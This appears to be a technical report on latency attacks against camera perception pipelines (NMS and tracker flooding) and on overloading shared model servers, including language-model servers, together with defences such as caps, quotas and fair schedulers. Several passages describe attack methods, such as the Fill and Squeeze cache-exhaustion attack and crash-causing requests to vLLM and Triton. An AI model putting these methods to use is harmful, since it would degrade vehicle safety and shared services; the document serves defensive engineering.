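Attacks on the tracker have produced much larger slowdowns. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, SlowTrack made tracking 453.8 times slower on average, and the whole camera pipeline 28.4 times slower. By the formula, tracking would normally have taken about 6% of the pipeline's time. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, later ran a version of the attack on a Jetson AGX Orin. Tracking time rose 43-fold, from 3.27 to 139.90 ms, and the pipeline became about 4.5 times slower. These slowdowns are much smaller than the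 original ones, but the added 137 ms still exceeds the 87 ms of slack in the car's braking budget.

A driver can't alter another car's image files, so some researchers project patterns onto surfaces in front of the camera. The survey reports that one such attack, DetStorm, increased the number of detected objects by 506% on average and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average delay of 2.5 seconds across several driving systems and three hardware set-ups. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers about 37 m in that time. In *SlowPerception*'s physical tests, Phantom Sponges and SlowTrack caused only about a tenth of this delay, because a projector can reach only part of what the camera films.

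The crash rates for these attacks come from simulators. SlowTrack's tests ran Apollo in the LGSVL simulator. The paper's abstract gives the crash rate of about 95% mentioned earlier, but its introduction gives 70%; both give about 30% for earlier attacks. SlowPerception succeeded in 97% of simulated tests, counting collisions and ignored stop signs as successes. All these rates depend on how the simulated car reacts to a late result.

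The strongest result from a physical vehicle concerns cooperative perception, in which nearby cars exchange sensor data by radio and combine it. In *CP-FREEZER*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) sent manipulated data to a test vehicle, which made processing more than 90 times slower, at over three seconds per frame. Every attempt succeeded. A car that accepts data from unknown senders therefore needs a limit on how much work each message can cause. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, is also vulnerable in principle. SlowLiDAR slowed six lidar detection pipelines, but the survey classifies that evidence as tests on the models alone, without a vehicle or driving simulator.

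### A re-evaluation that found little effect

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) concluded in *Latency NMS Attacks* that attacks on NMS are "just fantasy" in their current form. Their evaluation framework, EVADE, tests whether an attack still works when the hardware, model or file format changes. According to Gu and colleagues, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit applied EVADE to the four NMS attacks with public code, including Phantom Sponges and Overload. The tests covered seven hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models, three file formats and three image collections.

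None of the attacks transferred to another YOLO version, or even to another size of the same version, so an attacker would need to know exactly which detector a car uses. The attacks that rely on one fixed pattern also failed on images from a different collection, even when both collections showed road traffic. But converting the model to another file format didn't stop the attacks, and Overload still worked after the model's numbers were reduced to 8 bits.

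Monteuuis and colleagues measured how long NMS takes for different numbers of artificial boxes and compared these times with applications' latency budgets of 100 to 500 ms. With NMS on a GPU, no detector could produce enough boxes to exceed those budgets. On a CPU, NMS could take two seconds with YOLOv5, which can pass it about 25,000 boxes, but stayed below 500 ms with YOLOv8, which can pass it about 8,000.

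Much of the apparent disagreement with the attack papers is about the deadline. The 41.4 ms that Groundswell caused on YOLOv5s meets a 100 ms deadline but misses a 33 ms one. The 213 ms on the Jetson NX is harder to reconcile, unless NMS ran on the processor cores there.

EVADE's tests were also narrower than its conclusion. It tested one family of detectors and used artificial boxes to estimate the effect on each platform instead of timing every attack there. It left out DetStorm because the code wasn't public, and it didn't test attacks on the tracker. Monteuuis and Petit also co-wrote *CP-FREEZER*, so they don't reject latency attacks in general.

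An attack on NMS is therefore probably a minor risk for a team whose car uses a recent detector and runs NMS on a GPU. The tracker deserves more attention because its work can accumulate over many frames.

### Detectors without NMS

Detectors without NMS can still overload the tracker. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked three such detectors, YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, on a Jetson AGX Orin. Each detector calculates a fixed number of possible objects, so its running time changed by no more than 1%. But more of those objects passed the confidence threshold, and the tracker had to process them all.

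The effect depended on how strongly the attack altered the image. When it could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels, which is hard to see, a pipeline with the common tracker ByteTrack took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long and missed no 33 ms deadlines. At 32 levels, it took 6.9 times as long with the YOLOv10 object detector, and 62% of frames were late. Another tracker, OC-SORT, became so slow that the whole pipeline took 13.5 times as long and every frame was late. In a small test, random noise of up to 8 levels barely changed the number of detected objects, so ordinary camera noise probably wouldn't cause these slowdowns.

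A small slowdown can still be serious if the pipeline has little spare time before its deadlines. BoT-SORT, another tracker, first corrects each image for camera movement, which takes the same time however many objects there are. When combined with RT-DETR, it slowed by a factor of only 1.06 at 8 levels, but the pipeline missed 85% of its deadlines. It had already missed 70% at 4 levels, where the attack had almost no effect. A team using this pipeline needs a faster computer or a simpler tracker before it addresses attacks.

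RT-DETR also shows why a fixed limit inside the detector may not be enough. It can report at most 300 objects, compared with 8,400 possible positions in the YOLO detectors, so it was harder to flood on quiet roads. But in dense traffic it normally reports more objects than the others, about 23 per frame compared with six. In one test, the attack raised its count to 65, the highest of the three detectors, and more than doubled the tracker's running time.

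### Caps before and after the expensive step

An admission cap limits the work of a compute-heavy step by limiting how many items enter it. An emission cap limits how many items leave a step, and therefore how much work the next step does. The two are easy to confuse because software settings list both as a maximum number of boxes.

In the widely used Ultralytics software for YOLO detectors, the max_nms setting limits how many boxes enter non-maximum suppression (NMS), and max_det limits how many leave it. If 19,000 boxes enter and max_det is 300, NMS may still compare up to 180 million pairs before the software keeps the best 300. The default for max_nms is 30,000, which is more boxes than YOLOv5 or YOLOv8 can produce, so the setting has no effect on them unless someone lowers it. With a limit of 1,000, NMS would compare at most 499,500 pairs.

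A cap on the number of boxes kept could also reduce the work of non-maximum suppression (NMS) if the program stopped once it reached the cap. For 19,000 candidate boxes and a cap of 300, it would need at most 5.7 million comparisons. But Gu and colleagues point out that the version Ultralytics uses finishes the whole calculation before applying the cap.

EVADE's best-known defence is a cap on the number of boxes the detector outputs. Under attack, lowering max_det from 300 to 10 reduced the number of boxes left after NMS from 152–300 to 6–8. This doesn't show that NMS became faster, because max_det limits the number of boxes output however long NMS takes. The cap helps the tracker only partly. SlowTrack worked despite a limit of 500 boxes per frame because false tracks from earlier frames remained. The tracker therefore needs its own limits on both boxes and tracks.

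A third option is to limit how long NMS can run. Ultralytics supports this, but when the limit is reached, it skips the remaining images in the batch. On an inspection line that processes several parts at once, some parts would then get no result, so the gate must treat them as uninspected.

A cap should come before the first step whose work grows with the number of items. Some trackers use a second neural network to describe each object's appearance, so that they can recognise a person who reappears. TrackShield added caps to such a version of BoT-SORT, which cut its tracking time under attack from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds per frame, compared with a normal 0.11 seconds. The appearance network took about 10.85 of the remaining seconds, because it processed every box before the caps removed any.

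### Choosing the size of a cap

A cap on the number of items each step processes must be high enough for the busiest traffic and low enough for the step to finish before its deadline. To find the lower limit, the team replays recordings from its busiest roads and counts the items entering each step. To find the upper limit, it times each step on the target computer with increasing numbers of artificial items, while other programs compete for memory. If the busiest junction produces more items than the step can process before the deadline, no cap will work, and the team needs faster hardware or software, or a car that slows down on such roads.

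The time limits for all the steps must together fit within the frame deadline. Suppose the 20 ms pipeline consists of 17 ms for the network, 1 ms for NMS and 2 ms for tracking, with NMS capped at 5 ms and tracking at 12 ms. Testing each overload separately gives totals of 24 ms for NMS and 30 ms for tracking, both within the 33 ms deadline, but a frame that overloads both steps takes 34 ms and misses it. Lowering the tracking cap to 8 ms reduces the worst total to 30 ms.

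TrackShield sets each cap at the 99th percentile of normal use. At 30 frames a second, a single cap removes something from about 18 frames a minute, probably those with the most people in them. With several caps, the share is higher. In one replay of normal video, at least one cap removed something from 11.2% of frames, even though the researchers had set the caps using the same video. A cap based on the busiest scene the car must handle is safer, if the computer is fast enough.

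The software also needs a rule for which items to keep. Keeping the boxes with the highest confidence is simple, but an attacker may be able to produce false boxes that outrank real ones. TrackFlood also tested a separate limit for each region of the image, so that false boxes couldn't fill every place and exclude a pedestrian at the roadside. A designer could instead reserve places for objects that the car has tracked for some time and for new ones close to its path. Both groups can still contain false objects, but the software would be less likely to drop a person the car is about to hit.

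No one appears to have published measurements of how long non-maximum suppression (NMS) takes under attack with different limits on how many candidate boxes it accepts. The survey lists this data as missing, so each team has to measure it on its own detector.

### What happened when researchers capped a tracker

TrackShield adds three kinds of protection to ByteTrack. Its admission caps are always on, and in the main timing test they limited each frame to at most 564 comparisons between tracks and boxes. It also monitors six measures, such as the number of tracks and the share of boxes that match one. When these look unusual, it allows no more than 15 new tracks per frame. If at least three of the last five frames look unusual, it also deletes tracks that show at least two of three signs of being false: being new, having few matches and having low confidence.

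The six measures are all counts or ratios, so they don't change just because the chip gets hot or another program slows it down. An alarm based on running time would go off in those cases even without an attack.

Gu and colleagues tested each part separately on the Jetson AGX Orin. The normal pipeline was already too slow for a 33 ms deadline, so they set the deadline at 50 ms.

| Situation | Average number of tracks | Tracking time | Frames over 50 ms |
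|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no protection | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no protection | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, only limits on new tracks and deletion | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 100% |
| Attack, only admission caps | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

The admission caps removed most of the delay, but frames still missed the deadline. The pipeline normally took about 40 ms, which left 10 ms of slack. With the caps alone, tracking took 9 ms longer than normal, and the attack added a few milliseconds elsewhere. The remaining tracking delay came largely from tracks that the caps had excluded from matching but not deleted, which the tracker still had to update. Deleting tracks as well brought nearly all frames within the deadline.

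TrackShield kept the tracker on time, but the output still wasn't useful. A separate accuracy test used video containing 12,075 correct positions of people. Under attack, the unprotected tracker missed 8,263 of them and reported 189,508 false ones. With TrackShield in one configuration, the tracker reported only 44 false positions, but it found only 28 of the correct ones. A planner using this output could treat a crowded street as empty.

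The protected system must therefore report the objects it keeps and also warn that it is discarding others. The planner can then treat the output as incomplete and slow down, brake or switch to another sensor. Without this warning, TrackShield could replace a late output, which a watchdog can detect, with one that arrives on time but is wrong.

In normal driving, the protection also added about 1 ms to tracking and lowered the usual accuracy score for trackers from 57.57% to 56.51%. This score is 100% minus missed objects, false objects and changes of identity, counted as a share of all correct positions. But when the researchers made the alarm more sensitive, it went off on 99.8% of normal frames, TrackShield deleted every new track on nearly all of them, and the score fell to 17.43%.

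In one of the seven videos in the timing tests, the attack raised the average number of tracks only from 41.5 to 50.2, but TrackShield still reduced it to 4.0. That video normally had the most tracks of the seven, so the protection may remove far too many tracks in crowded scenes, where accuracy matters most.

The results also come from attacks designed for an unprotected tracker. An attacker who knows about TrackShield can't exceed its limit on comparisons but could overload a step that it doesn't cover. The survey describes TrackShield as closer to having been tested from end to end than any other defence it reviewed. Zonghua Gu is the lead author of the survey, *TrackShield* and *TrackFlood*, so that assessment isn't independent.

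### Training the detector and filtering the image

Another approach is to stop the detector from producing false boxes. *Can't Slow Me Down* (Wang, 2025) describes training a detector on attacked images so that it learns to ignore false objects in the background. On a Jetson Orin NX, this raised the detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second, enough to keep up with a camera running at 30 frames a second.

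Robust training lowers the number of false boxes but sets no maximum, so a new attack may still succeed. It also doesn't help with a real crowd, because the detector is supposed to find those people. An admission cap is therefore still needed, although it will probably discard fewer real objects.

Changing the image before detection can also disrupt an attack. In *Beyond PhantomSponges*, Schoof, Koffas and colleagues tested a defence that resizes each image. It cut NMS time on an attacked YOLOv5 detector by up to 90.18%. EVADE found that JPEG compression removed nearly all the false boxes from three of the four attacks it tested on one YOLOv8 model, but the fourth, Overload, left 55. A different attack left 64 false boxes on another model.

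These filters need little computation, and some cameras compress their images anyway. But the attacks in the EVADE tests weren't designed with the filters in mind. In related research on a server shared by several users, attackers who took the filters into account defeated all 12 that were tested. An image filter is therefore useful as an extra layer of defense, but the system shouldn't depend on it to meet its deadline.

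### What caps cost in crowded scenes

*TrackFlood* also measured what a simple admission cap between the detector and the tracker would discard from normal traffic. This test used the weaker attack, with changes of up to 8 levels.

| Detector | Cap per frame | Normal detections kept | Slowdown under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 100% | 1.08 times |
| RT-DETR | 40 | 97% | 1.07 times |
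| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06 times |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01 times |
| YOLO26 | None | 100% | 1.17 times |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10 times |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03 times |

A cap of 10 would be a poor choice, because the car would lose more than half of what RT-DETR normally detects to avoid an 8% slowdown that made no frame late. A cap of 40 would discard almost no detections in normal traffic and would limit a much stronger flood, although Gu and colleagues didn't test it against one. They counted only how many detections remained, not whether the discarded ones were real objects or how far away those objects were, so the effect on safety could be smaller or larger than the percentages suggest.

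The same caution applies to EVADE's max_det value of 10. It matched the largest number of objects in any one image in a general photo collection, and a busy junction can easily contain more.

A cap does much less harm on an inspection line than in a car, which still has to avoid every pedestrian beyond the cap. If a camera normally finds no more than five possible defects on a part and suddenly finds 300, the software can stop at a limit of, say, 50 and reject the part. The part may be badly damaged, or a printed pattern may have confused the detector, but someone should look at it in either case.

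## Dividing a shared model server among its users

Caps on boxes and tracks limit the work that one camera frame can cause, but not the number of frames that arrive. That number matters when several production lines or many vehicles send images to the same model server. Engineers call each of these users a tenant. One tenant can delay all the others even if none of its images are faulty, much as one program on a vehicle's chip can slow the other programs. A tenant suffers starvation when its requests wait too long because others hold the shared resource. Its engineers can spend hours looking for the fault in their own equipment.

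### From the camera to the graphics processor

When a request arrives, the server program checks it and unpacks the image. The request then waits in a queue until the GPU is free. The program usually sends the GPU several waiting images as a batch, because processing eight images together takes far less than eight times as long as processing one. The GPU must have enough memory for the model and its intermediate results. Finally, the program sends each tenant its verdict.

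A request can disrupt the server before it enters the queue. A small compressed file may unpack into gigabytes, and if that exhausts the server's memory, tenants with requests already in the queue lose their results too.

The simplest rule for the queue is first come, first served. In the first section, one line sent 500 archived images for re-checking all at once. If the server can process 100 images a second and three lines normally send it 20 each per second, the backlog shrinks by only 40 images a second. For about ten seconds, every new image waits longer than the 950 ms deadline in the earlier inspection example. The other two lines send about 400 images in that time, and all of those parts reach the gate without a verdict.

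Large batches cause shorter delays, which a priority rule can't prevent because a GPU normally finishes a batch once it has started. If one tenant sends 64 images in a single request that takes 500 ms, an urgent image that arrives just afterwards waits half a second.

Loading a model can take even longer. A server may offer more models than fit into GPU memory, and a request for one that isn't loaded makes the server remove another. Reading a 6 GB model from a disk at 3 GB/s takes two seconds. Two tenants who take turns using different large models could keep the server loading most of the time. The operator can prevent this by keeping the production lines' models in memory permanently.

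Language models add a further problem because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. A factory might use a language model that also accepts images to describe unusual defects, and most recent research on shared servers concerns such models. A language model reads the whole prompt and then writes its answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time. For every answer in progress, it uses a part of GPU memory called the key-value cache to store intermediate values for all the tokens so far. When this cache is full, no new request can start.

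All tenants often depend on a single server process. If a request crashes it, every tenant loses service until the process restarts and reloads its models.

### How waiting times grow near full load

The simplest mathematical model of such a server is the M/M/1 queue. It assumes that requests arrive at random, that processing times vary at random around an average, and that one processor serves an unlimited queue in order of arrival. If the server can process *μ* requests a second and *λ* arrive, the mean response time, including processing, is

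1/(*μ* − *λ*)

The share of requests that take longer than a time *t* is e^(−(*μ* − *λ*)*t*). With a capacity of 100 requests a second, three inspection lines would see these response times:

| Situation | Requests per second | Mean response | 99th percentile | Later than 950 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines at 20 | 60 | 25 ms | 115 ms | Practically none |
| One line rises to 55 | 95 | 200 ms | 921 ms | 87 in 10,000 |
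| The server limits that line to 25 | 65 | 29 ms | 132 ms | Practically none |
| All three lines send 25 | 75 | 40 ms | 184 ms | Practically none |

When one line rises from 20 to 55 images a second, total demand grows by 58%, but every line's mean response time becomes eight times as long. The two lines that changed nothing now far exceed the earlier limit of one late verdict in 10,000. Together they send 40 images a second, so about 1,250 of their parts an hour get no verdict in time.

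If the busy line rises to 65 requests a second, the server receives 105 and its queue grows by five every second. After about 20 seconds, every new request waits longer than 950 ms. The server still completes 100 requests a second, but its goodput, the number of requests it completes in time each second, has fallen to zero.

Response times on real inspection lines should be somewhat shorter than the formula predicts, because cameras take pictures at regular intervals and an image model needs about the same time for each. With constant processing times and random arrivals, the mean response time at 95 requests a second would be 105 ms instead of 200 ms. Response times would still rise steeply near full load. The same happens in queues served by people, such as remote staff who answer cars' requests for help.

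### More demand from the same number of requests

Many companies save money by running a small model on a local device and sending only the difficult images to a larger model on a shared server. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the rule that decides which images to send. In the system studied, an image goes to the server if the small model's probabilities for its two most likely answers differ by less than 0.72. Normally, 46.3% of images met this condition. After the researchers altered the images slightly to make the small model unsure, 99.9% did. This caused the 2.16-fold rise in demand mentioned in the first section, although the attackers submitted no more images than before.

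The team then simulated the queue, using processing times measured on an Nvidia A100 GPU. Fifty clients each submitted one image a second, and half of them were attackers. The server needed 27.4 ms per image, so it could process 36.5 a second, and it refused new requests when it already held 64. The attack raised its load from 63% to about 100% of capacity. The effect on legitimate clients depended on how their requests arrived:

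| Arrival of requests | Normal 99th percentile | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 166 ms | 1,737 ms | 10.46 times |
| Regularly, all clients at once | 757 ms | 1,712 ms | 2.26 times |
| Regularly, at different moments | 133 ms | 1,702 ms | 12.8 times |
| In groups of four | 302 ms | 1,643 ms | 5.44 times |

The times under attack are all similar because a full queue of 64 requests takes 64 × 27.4 ms, or about 1.75 seconds, to process. The factor by which the time increases therefore depends mostly on how fast the server was before the attack, and it is smallest for the server that was already slow. The table also suggests that a factory could make its normal 99th percentile far lower, at no cost, by having the cameras on different lines take their pictures at different moments instead of all sending at once.

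An attacker wouldn't need full knowledge of the small model. Gu and colleagues raised the share of images sent to the server to 88.5%, with at most 31 tries per image, by observing only whether each image went there. The response time would probably reveal this to an attacker. Adding one fixed pattern to every image raised the share to 78.75%. An attacker who could choose the images could send difficult ones. A dirty lens or parts from a new supplier might also make the small model unsure, and the server would then overload without an attack.

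The simulation left out network delays, and the researchers altered image files directly instead of putting anything in front of a camera. But the queue would behave the same way whatever caused the extra demand.

### Long answers and a full cache

In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether one user's long answers delay other users. They used vLLM, a popular open-source server program for language models, on Nvidia L40S GPUs with 48 GB of memory. In one test, when half to three quarters of the requests came from an attack that makes a model keep writing, other users waited only about 3% to 6% longer for the first token of their answers.

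With continuous batching, a server starts a new request as soon as any answer in the batch is complete. A long request therefore occupies only one place, while the server continues to process short requests in the others. Older servers waited until every answer in a batch was complete before starting the next batch.

This protection fails when the key-value cache is full. Wang and colleagues designed an attack called Fill and Squeeze to reach that point cheaply. In the fill phase, the attacker sends prompts that produce long answers until little memory is free. Since vLLM admits requests in order of arrival, a large request that doesn't fit blocks the smaller ones behind it, even if they would fit. In the squeeze phase, the attacker adds just enough short requests to make the server interrupt answers it has already begun. The server must later restore or recalculate the stored values for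 those answers, which delays everyone.

An ordinary user can't see how full the cache is, but an attacker can estimate it by measuring the time between tokens in their own answers. This time grows as the cache fills because the GPU has to read the stored values for each new token. The researchers trained a small model to make the estimate.

With the language model Qwen3-8B, the attack used 180 requests and raised other users' mean wait for a first token from 0.15 to 11 seconds. With Gemma3-12B, it used 302 requests and raised the mean wait from 0.13 to 98 seconds. Each attack cost less than a dollar at the assumed prices.

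Long answers alone are more harmful than the first test suggests. In the main comparison, an older attack that ignored the state of the cache raised the mean wait to 10.6 seconds with Gemma and 13.3 seconds with a DeepSeek model. Fill and Squeeze with ordinary text prompts caused a shorter wait on the DeepSeek model, 5.3 seconds. The harm depends on whether the answers fill the memory, which a few tenants with long documents could do by accident when the server is busy.

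The server ran with default settings, which set no memory limit for each tenant. When the researchers spread the model over eight GPUs, the attack had little effect because the cache was larger.

### Requests that crash the server

A slow server recovers when demand falls, but a crashed one has to restart. Security advisories from 2025 and 2026 describe many ways to crash or exhaust vLLM and Triton, Nvidia's server program for image models and other neural networks.

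Missing limits caused several of these flaws. A vLLM user can ask for more than one answer to the same prompt, and versions before 0.19.0 didn't limit how many. OSV's *GHSA-3mwp-wvh9-7528* (2026) warns that a single request from someone without a login could take down a production server. NixOS adds that the program made millions of copies of the request and ran out of memory before the request reached the scheduling queue, so even a fair scheduler couldn't have prevented the crash. Version 0.19.0 fixed this flaw, but according to NixOS, versions from 0.19.0 until 0.26.0 accepted an unlimited list of prompts in one request.

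OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2021* (2026) describes an older vLLM flaw in which a single request with an enormous header exhausted the server's memory.

Triton had similar flaws. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) reports that very large requests could overflow part of its memory. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24146* reports that requests with a large number of outputs could crash versions before 26.02, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-24264* concerns highly compressed data. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-47628* (2026) lists a flaw that let attackers without a login use up unlimited resources.

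Other crashes came from small requests with unexpected contents. OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (2026) describes how a one-pixel image could crash vLLM when it served the Idefics3 vision model. On an inspection line, a cropping error could produce such an image without an attacker. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* reports that vLLM checked the number of dimensions in some image data but not the size of each one. A Triton function failed to catch an error caused by invalid data, according to Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server EVBufferToJson Uncaught Exception Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026).

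Checking each request separately can miss some of these flaws. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes a crash caused by starting and cancelling several requests in a particular combination. No client had service until the worker process restarted.

A request can also stay within every limit and still delay other users. VulDB's *Soumettre #814645* describes a test of vLLM 0.19.0 on an Nvidia H100 in which the tester requested 16 answers and the probabilities of 20 alternatives for each token. Another user's wait for a first token rose from about 13 ms to 18 seconds. In 18 seconds, an inspection line running at 20 parts a second would send 360 parts past the gate. The figures come from the reporter's own test, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-9540* rates the flaw as moderate.

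A shared model server needs repeated updates. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) recommended Triton 26.01 in March to fix three denial-of-service flaws, but by September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) listed versions up to 26.06 as vulnerable. A factory should install each update on a test server first, because a new version may be slower or contain new faults. It should also keep the shared server off the public internet and require each production line to log in.

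### Quotas and size limits

The operator can start with controls that need only a change of settings, such as a per-tenant quota, which limits how much each tenant may send. Servers often implement the quota as a token bucket, in which each request uses up one permit (these "tokens" are unrelated to words). If the bucket holds *B* permits and gains *R* more each second, a tenant can send at most *B* + *R* × *t* requests in *t* seconds. In the inspection example, a bucket that holds 10 permits and gains 25 a second would allow a short burst but stop the busy line from sending 55 requests a second for long.

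Quotas protect the tenants only if their total is less than the server can handle. Three lines with quotas of 25 requests a second each send at most 75 a second, apart from short bursts, and the mean response time at that rate is 40 ms. A fourth line would raise the total to 100, and the wait would have no limit under the M/M/1 formula.

A quota can also waste capacity. In *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) replayed requests based on the logs of a public chatbot site, with 27 clients sharing one GPU. A quota of five requests a minute per client kept response times similar for everyone, but the server produced only about 340 tokens a second, compared with 779 without a quota. Higher quotas brought output up to 747, but the long waits returned.

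The number of requests is also a poor measure of work, because one request may contain one image or 64, and one answer may have 50 tokens or 6,000. The server needs limits on the number of images in each request, their dimensions after unpacking, the number of answers and the length of each, and it should check these before it reserves memory. For language models, Wang and colleagues expect a strict cap on answer length, or a quota on each tenant's share of the cache, to prevent the "fill" phase of their attack. The cache quota must cover a whole company or factory, since an attacker with several accounts could otherwise combine their allowances.

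One tenant's refused request can also block other tenants. *Cooldown Landmines* (2026) examines gateways, programs that pass requests from many tenants to one or more model servers. When a request hit a rate limit, the gateway temporarily stopped using that route for every tenant. In one test, each of two tenants had an allowance of 24 requests, but the shared pool could take only 16 in the same period. Tenant A stayed within its allowance, yet the gateway then refused tenant B, which had been idle. The model server answered immediately when the researchers contacted it directly.

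In a test on one computer with very short bursts, refusals lasted 12 times as long as the burst that caused them with a pause of 5 seconds, and 98 times as long with a pause of 40 seconds. When the gateway applied the pause only to the tenant that had caused it, the other tenant had service again. Before setting quotas, a factory should check whether its gateway pauses all tenants after a burst from one, because this could stop production lines that did not cause the burst.

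### Sharing by turns instead of order of arrival

A fair scheduler can protect tenants from one another without wasting idle capacity. If each image takes about 10 ms, the scheduler can keep a queue for each production line and process one image from each in turn. When one line sends 500 archived images, a new image from another line waits for the image in progress and at most one from each of the other two lines, or about 30 ms. The archived images should have their own low-priority queue so that they don't delay images of new parts from the same line.

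Taking turns is less fair when requests differ greatly in size. Sheng and colleagues addressed this with the Virtual Token Counter, an early fair scheduler for language models. It works in four steps:

1. Each client has a counter. The scheduler adds one for every token of the client's prompts and two for every token of the answers, because answers take more work.
2. When there is room in the batch, the scheduler admits a request from the waiting client with the lowest counter.
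3. It updates the counters as the model writes, so it doesn't need to know the length of an answer in advance.
4. When a client returns after a break, the scheduler raises its counter to the level of the active clients. Otherwise, a client could save up credit overnight and then take over the server in the morning.

Sheng and colleagues proved a limit on how much the service to two constantly busy clients can differ. In a test with one light and one heavy client, the light client's response time hardly changed as the heavy client sent more requests.

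*Equinox* (2025) points out that equal token counts don't guarantee equal treatment, because the same number of tokens can take very different amounts of the server's resources to process. It therefore keeps two counters, one for the service each user receives and one for the resources they use.

Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Token Latency Fairness*, criticise such schedulers for balancing totals over a long period while individual requests still wait far too long. They ran a language model on one A100 GPU for four clients, each sending a 1,000-token request every two seconds. Three light clients requested 50-token answers, and the fourth requested 6,000-token answers. The table shows how long the light clients waited for their first token and how much output the server generated for all four clients.

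| Method | 99th-percentile wait | Total output per second |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served (SGLang) | 217 s | 1,402 tokens |
| Virtual Token Counter | 92.5 s | 1,145 tokens |
| DLPM, which also favours reuse of cached text | 73.7 s | 1,197 tokens |
| Fixed share of the cache for each client | 0.90 s | 860 tokens |
| FairInference, set to allow 5 s of extra delay | 1.14 s | 1,261 tokens |

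The Virtual Token Counter probably did badly here because it only controls which request enters the batch next. A long answer keeps its memory until it is complete. The cache had room for about 320,000 tokens, so about 45 long requests of up to 7,000 tokens each could fill it and leave no room for the client whose turn it was.

FairInference, the scheduler that Bali and colleagues built, gives every token a deadline. The deadline is the estimated time the token would have arrived if each client had its own equal share of the machine, plus a fixed tolerance that the operator chooses. The scheduler works first on whatever is closest to its deadline, and reserves part of the cache for clients whose stored values would take too long to restore.

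This is much closer to what an inspection line needs, because the tolerance can go directly into the time budget. But the estimates can be wrong, and the guarantee holds only if prompts arrive below a certain rate, so the server still needs quotas. Giving each user a fixed share of the cache is much simpler and made the wait slightly shorter. It also reduced total output by about a third, which an operator with spare capacity may gladly accept.

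### Reserving capacity

Fair scheduling treats all tenants alike, but an inspection result for a moving part is more urgent than a monthly report. The server can reserve capacity for urgent tenants or serve them first. *GateDrain* includes a defence, Bounded Escalation, that does both, and shows which tenants get worse service as a result.

Bounded Escalation separates logged-in clients from anonymous ones. Each identity has a token bucket of five permits, which refills at 0.69 permits a second. Anonymous clients may use only 32 of the server's 64 places, and the server always takes waiting requests from logged-in clients first. An optional cap limits all anonymous clients together to about 15 requests a second. If the server refuses a request, the client uses the answer from its small local model.

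Gu and colleagues tested each part against 25 attackers who posed as 250 anonymous clients. Twelve of the 25 legitimate clients had a login.

| Protection | 99th percentile, logged-in clients | 99th percentile, all legitimate clients | Legitimate anonymous requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Limit per identity | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Reserved places | 886 ms | 878 ms | 1.9% |
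| Priority for logged-in clients | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| All three | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| All three and the total cap | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

The limit per identity barely helped, because 250 identities at 0.69 requests a second each were together allowed 172 requests a second, nearly five times what the server can process. Reserving places in the queue for logged-in clients only halved the delay, because they could still wait behind 32 anonymous requests, which take 877 ms to process (32 × 27.4 ms). Giving logged-in clients priority solved the problem for them but starved anonymous clients.

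The total cap shortened the wait for everyone the server admitted, but refusals of legitimate anonymous requests rose from 2.8% to 52.1%. This was mostly because the attackers sent 25 requests a second and the legitimate anonymous clients sent about six, while the cap let in about 15. The server couldn't distinguish the two groups, so it refused roughly half of the requests from each. Refused clients had to rely on the weaker local model, and the researchers estimate that accuracy across all legitimate clients fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

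A public service would find this drawback hard to avoid, but a factory can avoid most of it by giving every line a login, so that no legitimate line is in the anonymous group. Logged-in clients had at most 1.3% of their requests refused. That is still far above one missing verdict in 10,000, so the buckets need more permits if the lines sometimes send bursts. Faulty software on a logged-in line can also flood the server, so the limit per identity should apply to logged-in lines too, as it does in Bounded Escalation.

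### Dividing a graphics processor

Quotas and schedulers work inside the server program, but several server programs may also share one GPU. Nvidia's GPUs offer three main ways to do this. With time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole GPU. The Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on it at the same time. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware into up to seven parts.

| | Speed | Memory | Faults |
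|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | No guaranteed share | No hardware partition | No hardware isolation |
| MPS | Adjustable limit on processing threads, but no guaranteed throughput | Separate address spaces, but shared cache and bandwidth | A fatal GPU fault can affect every program on that GPU |
| MIG | Fixed share of processors, cache and bandwidth | Fixed, separate share | A program's failure stays in its own part |

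Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)*, part of the documentation for a tool that assigns GPUs to programs, contrasts MIG's hardware isolation with time-slicing. The cloud company Thunder Compute says time-slicing has no isolation and no guaranteed quality of service, so it is best for development and other work that can wait.

MPS often uses a GPU more fully, but Kubernetes' *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service* warns that it offers no hard guarantee of throughput. Faults are a bigger concern for a production line. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* explains that programs can't read each other's GPU memory, but that a fatal fault reaches every program sharing the affected GPU. In the forum thread *Mps server meet sticky error when one process have segmentation fault*, a user deliberately crashed one program and the others failed, which NVIDIA staff confirmed is expected.

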